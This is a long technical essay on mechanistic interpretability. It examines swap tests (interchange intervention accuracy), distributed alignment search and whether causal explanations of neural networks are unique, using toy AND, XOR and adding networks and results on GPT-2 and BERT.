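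To divide up the inputs, they run the swaps for every pair of inputs under each algorithm. A pair scores 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one and 0 if it works in neither. Starting with the best-connected inputs, they add inputs to an algorithm's group for as long as the average score stays at or above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm, then repeat the process with the remaining algorithms and inputs.

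In layer 7 of the GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms at faithfulness thresholds from 90 to 100 per cent. At 80 per cent the advantage disappeared. A second model evaluated logical expressions with two truth values, three optional negations and either AND or OR, which makes 64 possible inputs. In its layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than half the inputs at 100 per cent faithfulness, while two kinds of combination covered 75 and 88 per cent. At a threshold of 80 per cent, every algorithm covered all 64 inputs, alone or combined.

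We can compare these figures with the score of an inert location, where a swap never changes the network's answer. This baseline can be calculated from the task. Suppose the algorithm's variable is the first truth value after its optional negation. A swap changes that variable half the time, and the change affects the answer half the time, because the other side of an AND or OR often determines the answer alone. The algorithm therefore predicts a changed answer for only a quarter of swaps, so an inert location scores 75 per cent. A threshold of 0.8 is barely above that, so full coverage at 0.8 is weak evidence.

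The coverage at 100 per cent faithfulness needs the same caution. An inert location passes every swap among the 32 inputs that share a value of this variable, which are half of all the inputs. If we add a second algorithm whose variable is the first optional negation itself, 16 of the remaining 32 inputs share a value of that variable, and an inert location passes every swap among those too. Together the two algorithms cover 75 per cent of the inputs, even though neither location has any effect.

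The locations in GPT-2 may not have been inert, since the method that found them looks for locations whose swaps have the predicted effect. But 75 per cent coverage can't show this, whereas a separate score for the swaps where the algorithm predicts a change could. The 88 per cent result is more persuasive, because two inert locations could not have reached it for the pair of algorithms involved. The arithmetic results also have a lower baseline, since an inert location covers only 100 of the 1,000 sums for any one algorithm.

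### Should an algorithm be allowed exceptions?

Researchers can combine algorithms so that the hypothesis includes the exceptions, or they can keep one simple algorithm and accept that the network sometimes departs from it. Researchers who choose differently may agree on the result of every swap and still disagree about which algorithm the network runs.

It is easy to write an algorithm for the AND network that includes the exception. Each intermediate variable can be false, weakly true or strongly true. V1 is strongly true on (1, 0), weakly true on (1, 1) and false otherwise. V2 is strongly true on (1, 1), weakly true on (0, 1) and false otherwise. The output is true when neither variable is false and at least one is strongly true. This algorithm agrees with the network on all 16 swaps.

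It is also a worse explanation in some respects. Each variable now depends on both inputs, and the distinction between weak and strong truth isn't needed to compute AND. A reader learns more, and more quickly, from being told that H1 carries the first input with one kind of exception. If the algorithm had to include every exception, the description of a large network could end up no easier to understand than the network itself.

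In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues suggest that a general habit of choosing simple algorithms may also lead to better predictions. If a larger system tends to correct the occasional exception, the simple algorithm describes the ideal that these corrections move the system towards. Treating the exception as a misrepresentation may then help to explain a wrong answer.

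Strictly speaking, though, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, such a network implements the algorithm that includes the exception. The simpler algorithm can't predict the swaps already tested any better than the exact one, which makes no mistakes on them. Any advantage has to come from new inputs or new swaps, so someone has to test those. Exceptions must also be limited somehow, because otherwise we could call the inert neuron V1 with four exceptions.

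The appeal to misrepresentation works better for BERT than for the AND network. When BERT mislabels a sentence pair, it is wrong by the dataset's labels, whichever algorithm we prefer. The AND network answers all four inputs correctly and departs from the algorithm only when someone performs a swap, so training had nothing to correct. Calling H1's value on (1, 1) a misrepresentation would assume that H1 was supposed to be V1, which is the claim in dispute.

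We should therefore tolerate exceptions only if they are rare among the swaps for which the hypothesis predicts a change, and if we can say in advance when they will occur. H1's failures follow a clear rule, so we can predict them, but they make up a quarter of those swaps, the same ones on which an inert neuron would fail. We can fairly say that H1 mostly carries the first input, but not that it is V1.

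## What if the variable is spread over several neurons?

H1 is not V1 because the first input is spread over both of the AND network's hidden neurons. Rotating the hidden state gives coordinates that do match the algorithm.

### Turning the coordinates

Picture the hidden state as a point on a plane, with H1 measured across and H2 measured up. Any other pair of perpendicular axes describes the same point equally well. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues rotate the hidden state by −20 degrees, which gives the coordinates

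$$Y_1 = 0.940\,H_1 + 0.342\,H_2$$

$$Y_2 = -0.342\,H_1 + 0.940\,H_2$$

If we substitute the formulas for H1 and H2, the second input cancels out of Y1 and the first cancels out of Y2. What remains is Y1 = x1 and Y2 = x2. The network's weights had turned the input by 20 degrees, and the rotation turns it back. In the new coordinates, the rule that H1 + H2 must exceed 1.8 becomes

$$1.28\,Y_1 + 0.60\,Y_2 > 1.8$$

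To swap Y1, we rotate both hidden states, replace the base's Y1 with the source's, and rotate back. In the case that failed before, the source was (1, 1) and the base was (0, 1). The base has Y1 = 0 and Y2 = 1, so the swap produces Y1 = 1 and Y2 = 1. Rotating back gives H1 = 0.598 and H2 = 1.282. They total 1.879, so the network outputs true, as the algorithm predicts. This swap changes both neurons. The earlier one also set H1 to 0.598 but left H2 at 0.940, omitting the 0.342 that a true first input adds to H2.

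Any swap of Y1 gives the network the same hidden state it would have on an input made of the source's first value and the base's second. The network answers all four inputs correctly, so all 16 swaps agree with the algorithm, as do all 64 combinations in which Y1 and Y2 come from different sources.

The single-neuron test therefore gave a false negative. Testing a larger group would not have helped, because the only larger group is both neurons, and swapping both replaces the second input along with the first. In the hand-built sameness network, each verdict has its own neurons, so we can swap a whole group without rotation. We need new axes only when the same neurons carry more than one variable.

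With the paper's weights, any rotation between about −14 and −23 degrees passes all 16 swaps. At −15 degrees, Y1 still contains a little of the second input, but too little to change any output. A perfect score therefore shows only that a coordinate is close enough to the variable for the output rule to give the right answers, not that the two are equal.

### Are neurons the right units?

In the AND network, the neurons have no special status, because we could rotate the hidden layer, adjust the output weights to compensate, and get two different neurons that produce the same answers. A network with ReLU is less flexible, because ReLU sets each neuron's negative values to zero separately. This makes the neurons' own axes different from other directions, and training might favour them.

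*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes two competing assumptions. Under the privileged bases hypothesis, networks encode information along the axes of their neurons. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode information in linear subspaces. A subspace can be spanned by one direction in the space of hidden states, like the Y1 axis, or by several, so a single neuron's axis is a special case.

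In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues argue that single neurons are not sufficient units because many are polysemantic, meaning they help represent several concepts. They trace this observation to work on neural networks in the 1980s. But they also worry that allowing only linear directions is too restrictive, and they would choose the units by experiment.

That experiment has a built-in bias towards directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that many swaps of individual neurons are rotated swaps in which the rotation changes nothing. The best rotation can therefore never score below the best choice of neurons. A higher score for directions is evidence that the network uses them only if the gap is larger than the extra freedom to choose a rotation would produce by itself.

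### How a search finds the rotation

We could work out the −20 degrees from the weights of the AND network. For a trained network with hundreds of neurons, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from swaps. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each variable. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation and then repeats these steps:

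1. Draw a base input and a source input, and run the algorithm to find the output it predicts after the swap.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the hidden states.
3. Rotate both hidden states, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the rest of the network compute its output from the altered state.
5. Measure how far this output is from the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.

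If the algorithm has two intermediate variables, some swaps replace both, taking each replacement value from its own source. The network's weights stay frozen, because otherwise the procedure could train the network to follow the algorithm instead of testing whether it already does.

We can write the altered hidden state as

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - M)\,R\,h_b + M\,R\,h_s\big]$$

Here h_b and h_s are the hidden states for the base and source, and R is the rotation. M keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, while I − M does the reverse. If R is the identity, the formula describes an ordinary swap of neurons.

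IIA would be a poor guide for step 5 because a small rotation usually changes no outputs. In the AND network, IIA stays the same from −14 to −23 degrees, so it doesn't indicate which way to rotate next. DAS instead minimises the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted output. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with the rotation, so gradient descent can minimise it. The researcher computes IIA after the search.

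A rotation preserves lengths and angles and loses no information, so rotating a hidden state and then rotating it back has no effect unless values are swapped in between. Geiger and colleagues note that other invertible maps would also work in principle and might suit variables that aren't encoded linearly, though more flexible maps make it easier to fit an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

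DAS does not choose the number of coordinates. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to language models, notes that finding the right number normally takes a manual search. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training a separate rotation for each candidate number and keeping the best.

The full rotation also takes a lot of computation in large layers. With 512 neurons, it has 512 × 512 entries, or about 262,000. If the variable needs only two coordinates, the search can learn just those two directions, which have 1,024 entries in total. The implementation in *MIB* does this.

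### A trained network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on the sameness task, which they call hierarchical equality. The network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and must compute

$$(w = x) = (y = z)$$

For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false.

Each object was a list of random numbers, four in the smaller version. The network had three hidden layers with ReLU, each with 16 neurons in the smaller version and 32 in the larger. After training on 1.92 million examples, it answered every test question correctly. The test used objects it had never seen, so it could not have done this by memorising particular objects.

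They compared the network with three algorithms, all of which solve the task:

- "Both equalities" computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two verdicts.
- "Left equality" stores only whether w = x and does everything else in the last step.
- "First object" stores a copy of w and does everything else in the last step.

For each algorithm, they trained rotations on 640,000 swaps, balanced so that half the predicted answers were true. If matching and non-matching pairs are equally common, swapping one verdict changes the predicted answer half the time. A location with no effect would then score 0.50, as would one that held only the final answer.

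These are some of the IIA scores they report:

| Method and location | Both equalities | Left equality | First object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons, layer 1, 1 coordinate per variable | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, layer 1, 8 coordinates per variable | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, layer 2, 8 coordinates per variable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, layer 3, 8 coordinates per variable | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
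| DAS, 32 neurons, layer 1, 16 coordinates per variable | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Nearest neuron-aligned alignment, layer 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Brute-force search over neuron groups, layer 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

"Both equalities" scores 1.00 in the first layer but falls to 0.50 by the third, perhaps because the network has by then combined the two verdicts into an answer. "First object" never rises far above 0.50, so the method did not make every algorithm fit. The network may still encode the first object, but in a form that a rotated swap cannot replace separately. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also found scores near 50 per cent for this algorithm, but further experiments suggested that the hidden state still encoded the object's identity.

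"Left equality" is the same account as "both equalities" with one variable left out, so its score of 0.90 in the 16-neuron network is puzzling. The rotation learned for "both equalities" included eight coordinates for the left verdict, and swapping them gave the right answer almost every time. If both scores come from the same trained network, those eight coordinates should have given "left equality" a score close to 1.00 too. The separate search for "left equality" evidently missed them. Gradient descent can stop at a rotation that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so a low DAS score can also be a false negative.

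The "brute-force" search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, although the order of neurons within a layer has no meaning, and it missed a better group for "both equalities". That group came from the nearest neuron-aligned alignment to the learned rotation, which was built by repeatedly finding the rotation's largest entry and pairing the corresponding coordinate and neuron. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the brute-force search.

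A complete search was feasible with 16 neurons. There are 12,870 ways to assign eight neurons to one verdict and eight to the other. The paper reports that testing 32 groupings took 31 seconds, so testing them all would have taken about three and a half hours. With 32 neurons, the number rises to about 600 million. Without the complete search, we know that DAS did much better than the groupings tested, but not how well the best grouping would have done.

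*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* later filled part of this gap by repeating the equality task with ten random seeds and scoring the results on swaps held back from training. It built each variable's group of neurons one neuron at a time, choosing whichever reduced the error most. This is a fairer test than sliding a window along the layer, but groups of neurons still generally did worst. Rotations again did well in the early layers and much worse in the third.

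The scores in the table are for the swaps used in training, and each is the best of three runs. Picking the best run is reasonable for finding out whether a good rotation exists, since a bad starting point can spoil a search. But the best score is little evidence of how reliably DAS finds one. Scoring on the training swaps is a smaller worry. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 free angles, but only 64 of them matter, because mixing the eight coordinates of one variable among themselves changes no swap. It would be hard to fit 640,000 swaps by accident with 64 adjustable numbers.

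### Does the variable split into its inputs?

Even a perfect score does not establish what the swapped coordinates contain. Suppose that an adding network has one neuron for x, one for y and one for z, and adds all three at the output. If we swap the first two neurons together, with the same base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6) as before, we get the 12 that the algorithm with S = x + y predicts. Every other pair of inputs also gives a match. But no hidden neuron adds x and y, and the results match because we always swap the two neurons together.

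We can show this by swapping only part of the supposed variable. Replacing only the neuron for x gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the same result as changing x in the input. If a single neuron already held x + y, we couldn't replace x separately.

Geiger and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They freeze the rotation they used to find the variable, then train a second rotation on that variable's coordinates alone, looking for half of those coordinates that can stand in for one of the variable's inputs. If they find such a half, the supposed variable may be a collection of its inputs.

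For the left verdict in the equality network, the second search looked for the identity of the first object and scored about 0.51. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network encodes an abstract relation of equality, detached from the objects. The result is evidence against the coordinates holding copies of the objects, although it adds little, because the search behind the "first object" scores had already failed to find such a copy anywhere in the layer. The coordinates could still hold a quantity such as the difference between the two objects. The hand-built network stores exactly that, and its differences can't be split into copies of the objects either. It is therefore safer to say that the coordinates determine whether the objects match than to say that they contain only the verdict.

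The same test gave a very different result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The first sentence entails the second because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so if people are not playing instruments, they are not playing sitars. The hypothesised algorithm therefore has two variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation.

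BERT solved the task perfectly, and DAS found a perfect match in layer 9, using 256 coordinates for each variable out of 768. The nearest neuron-aligned alignment scored only 0.51. (The paper lists the same nine brute-force scores for BERT as for the equality network, presumably a copying error, so they are no use for comparison.)

In the second search, half of the coordinates for word entailment could stand in for the identity of one word, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the supposed entailment variable is really a data structure holding the two words. As in the adding network, swapping both words together also swaps the relation between them. The algorithm therefore predicted the output correctly, but a reader who saw only the perfect score might wrongly conclude that BERT had already computed the relation by layer 9.

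Their conclusion depends on how they built the source sentences. They chose a new word that was more general or more specific than the base's first word, formed a new word pair, and placed it in a sentence template. If this pair kept the base's first word, as their description seems to imply, the source had the same relation that the algorithm predicted after the swap. Coordinates that held only the relation would then also pass the test for word identity. Sources with a different first word and the opposite relation would distinguish between the two explanations.

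### A larger space to search

Allowing rotations does not guarantee a match. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carry in column addition. Under the algorithm, changing the carry would change one digit of the answer in every test pair, so a location with no effect would have scored zero. On new problems, the best swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version of the model and 12.5 per cent in another. The carry may not have been at the chosen location, the model may have encoded it non-linearly, or the search may have missed it.

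The greater danger is that the search itself creates a match. Two neurons can be paired with two variables in only two ways, but there are infinitely many rotations to try. Every extra neuron adds more angles to adjust, and trying several layers, numbers of coordinates and random seeds gives the search more chances to find a match. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise the scores of even untrained networks when the hidden layer was very large.

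The BERT result is much more exposed to this danger than the equality result. Dividing 768 coordinates into two variables of 256, with 256 left over, leaves 196,608 adjustable numbers that affect the swaps. The search used 24,000 training swaps, each with one true-or-false answer to match, and the perfect score in layer 9 was measured on those same swaps. With so much freedom, only swaps not used in the search can show whether the rotation found a variable or merely fitted the examples.

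## Can several different algorithms pass the test in the same network?

Testing a rotation on new swaps can show that it only fitted the training examples, but even if it passes, a second algorithm might still fit the same network just as well.

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives a simple example of two algorithms that produce the same answer for every number x. One doubles x and then adds two, 2x + 2. The other adds one and then doubles the result, 2(x + 1). They differ only in their intermediate variable, which is 2x in the first and x + 1 in the second.

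Suppose a network computes this function through a single hidden neuron that holds x. With 1 as the base and 3 as the source, swapping in the neuron's value from the source changes the output from 4 to 8. The first algorithm predicts 8, because 2x becomes 6. The second also predicts 8, because x + 1 becomes 4. Both algorithms also predict the correct output for every other pair of inputs, so the neuron scores 100 per cent both as 2x and as x + 1.

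Morrison proposes to tell 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) apart by how quickly the network learns other functions. Changing 2x + 2 to 4x + 2 takes one new number, while changing it to 4x + 4 takes two. The reverse is true for 2(x + 1), since 4x + 4 is 4(x + 1). Morrison trained two networks from different starting weights and then retrained them on several such functions. One was faster at learning 4x + 4 and similar functions, the other at learning 4x + 2 and similar functions. So the distinction may matter for learning even though no swap reveals it. But two networks are only an illustration, and Morrison accepts that on this definition the algorithm depends partly on the learning rule and the training data.

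The adding network with separate neurons for x, y and z is a stronger example than this pair, which might differ only in labels because anyone who knows 2x can work out x + 1. Swapping the neurons for x and y together passes the test for an algorithm that computes x + y first. Swapping those for y and z together passes equally well for y + z first, and the remaining order, x + z first, passes too. Three algorithms therefore have perfect scores, and the neuron for y is part of x + y in one and part of y + z in another.

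### A network small enough to search completely

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common such rivals are. They borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria in use. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough that a computer can try every candidate.

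The first of their two searches began with algorithms, written as Boolean formulas whose parts serve as intermediate variables. "A or B, but not both", for example, has one variable for "A or B" and another for "not both". For each formula, they tried every way of pairing its variables with subsets of neurons, and called a mapping perfect if its IIA was 100 per cent. They counted only "minimal" mappings, those that no other mapping subsumes. They tested two formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including at least one for each formula.

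The second search began with circuits, which are parts of the network that they ran alone after removing all other neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate applied to the neurons that feed it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in total across all the circuits.

The larger number is less relevant to the swap test than it looks, because the second search didn't use swaps. It checked only that each neuron's reading followed from the readings of the neurons before it. An appendix lists 24 readings of one circuit, and they disagree about a neuron in the second hidden layer. To read a neuron as true or false, one has to choose a cut-off for its activation, and two cut-offs work here:

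| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Reading with cut-off 0.777 | Reading with cut-off 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | between the cut-offs | true | false |
| Exactly one true | above both | true | true |
| Both true | below both | false | false |

With the lower cut-off, the neuron represents "not both", and with the higher one it represents "exactly one", which is already the answer to XOR. The two readings are incompatible because they assign opposite values when both inputs are false.

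A single swap could decide between them. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), the output should stay true in every listed reading where the neuron means "not both", but become false in the reading where the neuron means "exactly one" and the output neuron copies it.

If two true-or-false variables both have perfect IIA at the same location, and both affect the output, they must be the same variable or each other's negation. The network gives one output for each base and source, so two algorithms that always match it must also match each other. If one variable had the same value on two sources and the other did not, the first algorithm would give the same output for both sources on every base, while the second would give different outputs on at least one base. Rival algorithms can therefore both pass the swap test only if they use different locations or variables with more than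 two values.

The 159 mappings passed the swap test, but that network was unusual. Among networks of the same width trained on a single gate, Méloux and colleagues found an average of about ten perfect mappings, spread over 2.7 algorithms. Among networks with at least one valid mapping, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one.

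By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three on several gates at once, the number of mappings fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly as more were added. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently.

### One algorithm in two places

An invented XOR network with three hidden neurons shows how the same variable can pass at two locations. P and R are both 1 when at least one input is true, and 0 otherwise. The third neuron is

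$$Q = 1 - 0.8\,(x_1 + x_2)$$

The network outputs true if P + Q + R exceeds 1.5. The total is 1 when both inputs are false, 2.2 when one is true and 1.4 when both are true, so every answer is correct.

Suppose the algorithm is "at least one, and not both", with "at least one" paired with neuron P and "not both" with Q. All 16 swaps of P and all 16 swaps of Q agree with the algorithm. But R always has the same activation as P and the same effect on the total, so R also passes as "at least one".

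More than one place in a network can therefore get a perfect score, and the adding network shows that more than one algorithm can too. IIA is calculated for one proposed alignment at a time, so a score of 100 per cent for one alignment doesn't show how many others would score the same.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They list the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a common gap between evidence and claim. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

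### Does it help to account for every neuron?

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard. IIA comes from causal abstraction, but the way they use it does not require an explanation to cover the whole network. They argue that full causal abstraction accounts for all of the network's states, and that anyone who leaves out a component must show that it has no causal role.

For the XOR network this works. If P alone is "at least one", R is a bypass, and swapping P and Q together exposes it. Suppose the network is processing (0, 1) and we overwrite both neurons with their values from (0, 0). The algorithm predicts false, because "at least one" is now false. The network's total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so it outputs true. If we instead treat P and R as a single group, every swap agrees, including those that take the two variables from different sources. "At least one" is located in P and R together,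 and neither neuron is the variable by itself. (One could also train a network so that unassigned neurons carry nothing.)

Constructive abstraction doesn't single out one algorithm for the adding network. All three orders of addition meet the definition with no neuron left over, and joint swaps agree with all three. A fourth algorithm, which keeps x, y and z separate until the end, also predicts what happens when we swap one neuron alone. Each of the other three lacks a variable for at least one of the neurons. The algorithm that computes x + y first, for instance, cannot express replacing x but not y. A rule that prefers the most detailed passing algorithm would select the fourth, but the resulting explanation would contain no intermediate sum.

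### When are two explanations the same?

Some of the rivals may be one explanation written in two ways. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on a second XOR network, and four passed, with 12 mappings in total. The first two, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons with true and false exchanged. The other two form a similar pair, and both contain a useless step in which the network combines the XOR it has already computed with "at least one" again.

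If we count relabelled formulas once, the four algorithms reduce to two and the 12 mappings to six. The published counts may therefore be too high by a factor of about two, if this network is typical. Two different algorithms still pass the test, and it remains unclear where "at least one" is located and whether the network includes the extra step.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. If passing the swap test counts as fitting, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equivalent, because any location that passes for one passes for the other. The three orders of adding x, y and z are not equivalent. For example, a network in which one neuron holds x + y and another holds z passes for the algorithm that adds x and y first. No swap in this network could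 pass for y + z, because it would have to replace y while keeping the base's x, and the hidden state doesn't contain x separately.

Nobody can list every network that fits an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether one network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If they can't tell which is closer, the two networks get a high "congruity" score.

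The method was tested on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, programmed by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six different algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

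The method could therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same answers, at least when the researchers had built the networks and knew what they computed. But for trained language models, Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside a circuit that earlier researchers had found. If several circuits fit equally well, the choice of circuit affects which components count as safe to alter, so researchers face the uniqueness problem again when they choose the circuit.

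In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits do the same job. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, all for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the words were. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare words generally also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests found a difference.

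That supports the equivalence reply for the copying task. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the functions of its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. When two explanations disagree, their equivalence should be measured for each task rather than assumed.

### Is it only a problem for toy networks?

XOR has only four combinations of input values, so an algorithm can easily pass the test by coincidence. The effect of training on several gates suggests that a richer task might leave fewer competing algorithms, while the effect of width suggests that a larger network would have more. Méloux and colleagues tried one somewhat larger case, a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

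In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different subnetworks that could do the same task, which was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. They added a penalty for reusing connections and found two subnetworks that chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, with only 96 in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Even without the penalty, 20 searches produced subnetworks with only 20 connections common to all of them, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one.

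This result shows that searches for a small, accurate subnetwork can arrive at different ones, but I would not conclude from it that GPT-2 runs two algorithms side by side. When Chen and colleagues removed the first subnetwork and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, roughly what guessing would give, even though the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 connections. So a subnetwork that can do the task in isolation may be unable to do it alongside the rest of the model.

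There is also evidence from individual neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually made the model rank the intermediate name above the right answer.

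Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. In one model, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked. The figures were 7 of 10 in the second model and 7 of 8 in the third. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the data.

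These experiments on language models show that the location is often not unique outside toy tasks. It is much less certain how often the algorithm is not unique, because none of the experiments paired a full algorithm with hidden states and then searched for rivals with equal IIA.

### Does it matter if there are several?

Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view that several explanations can coexist if each helps people predict or control the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that the best explanation depends partly on its use, since a crude intervention may need less detail than a guarantee about performance.

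The small networks partly support this view. In the XOR network, someone can treat either P or R as "at least one" and always correctly predict the result of swapping a single neuron, but they will make mistakes once they overwrite Q as well. Likewise, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equally good for predicting the results of swaps, but on Morrison's account they lead to different expectations about retraining.

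Joshi and colleagues make a more general objection to the pragmatic view. Nanda and colleagues propose that researchers judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the chosen task but fail elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises the same concern that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

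Some uses don't require a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model's behaviour may only require finding the right subspace, whereas editing knowledge requires the individual coordinates within it. They offer this as a direction for research, but the adding network already illustrates it. We can use the algorithm that adds x and y first to replace them together, even though no neuron holds their sum, but we need the algorithm that keeps them separate to change only y.

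## Can a network that does not run the algorithm still pass?

All three orders of addition passed in the same adding network because each correctly described what happens when we replace two of its neurons together. A more serious worry is that a network might pass the test for an algorithm unrelated to how it works. Philosophers had this worry about computation in general long before anyone swapped activations in a neural network.

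### The stone and the traffic light

On an early account of computation, a physical system runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that both go through matching sequences. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) objected that if nothing limits the pairing, almost any physical system runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues recall these "triviality arguments" in their paper on computational explanation.

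Suppose a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red, while a stone warms in the sun from 10 to 13 degrees. We can call the stone's state "red" at 10 degrees, "green" at 11, "amber" at 12 and "red" again at 13. The stone has gone through the same sequence as the light, but only because we chose the labels to fit.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a pairing must do more than match one sequence of whole states. If the program's state has several components, each needs its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do. The same must hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. A traffic light with a pedestrian button would change if someone pressed the button, and nothing about the stone corresponds to that.

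The swap test seems to meet these demands. It pairs each variable with its own neurons or coordinates, and each swap checks what happens when the variable takes a different value. But the researcher chooses the alignment map, the invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates before the swap. DAS restricts this map to rotations. The more freedom the researcher has in choosing it, the closer the test comes to labelling the stone.

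### A circuit that ignores one of its own verdicts

Geiger and colleagues show the problem with a small circuit for the sameness task. Here each of the four objects is either 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible inputs. As before, the algorithm checks whether the two objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two verdicts.

The circuit has two hidden units, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 when the first pair match, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No unit represents whether the second pair match. Swapping D1's value never changes the output, so the result agrees with the algorithm on only half of the 256 ordered pairs of input settings, which is chance level.

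We can describe the hidden state by D1 and a new coordinate E instead of by D1 and D2. E is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 when they differ.

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 (the output) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 |

E gives the verdict on the second pair in every row. The new description also loses no information, because we can recover D2 by checking whether D1 and E are equal.

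In one example, the base has a first pair that differs and a second pair that matches, and the source has the opposite pattern. Both give the output 0. In the new coordinates, the base is D1 = 0, E = 1. Replacing D1 with the source's value gives D1 = 1, E = 1, and translating back gives D2 = 1. The output changes to 1, as the algorithm predicts when both verdicts are "same". Every other swap also matches the algorithm's prediction, including swaps that take the two verdicts from different sources.

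The circuit passes because we supply the algorithm's last step, comparing the two verdicts, which the circuit never performs. We do this whenever we use the map, since translating back to D2 means comparing D1 with E.

In the original circuit, the swap that sets the first verdict to "same" has to fix D1 at 1 and also change D2 so that it checks only whether the second pair match. That is a large alteration for what looked like a change to one variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out more generally that an exact match under such a translation guarantees that the two models' interventions agree, but doesn't establish where the original system represents each variable.

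No rotation could have produced this match. We can rewrite the formula for a rotated swap as

$$h' = h_b + R^{-1}MR\,(h_s - h_b)$$

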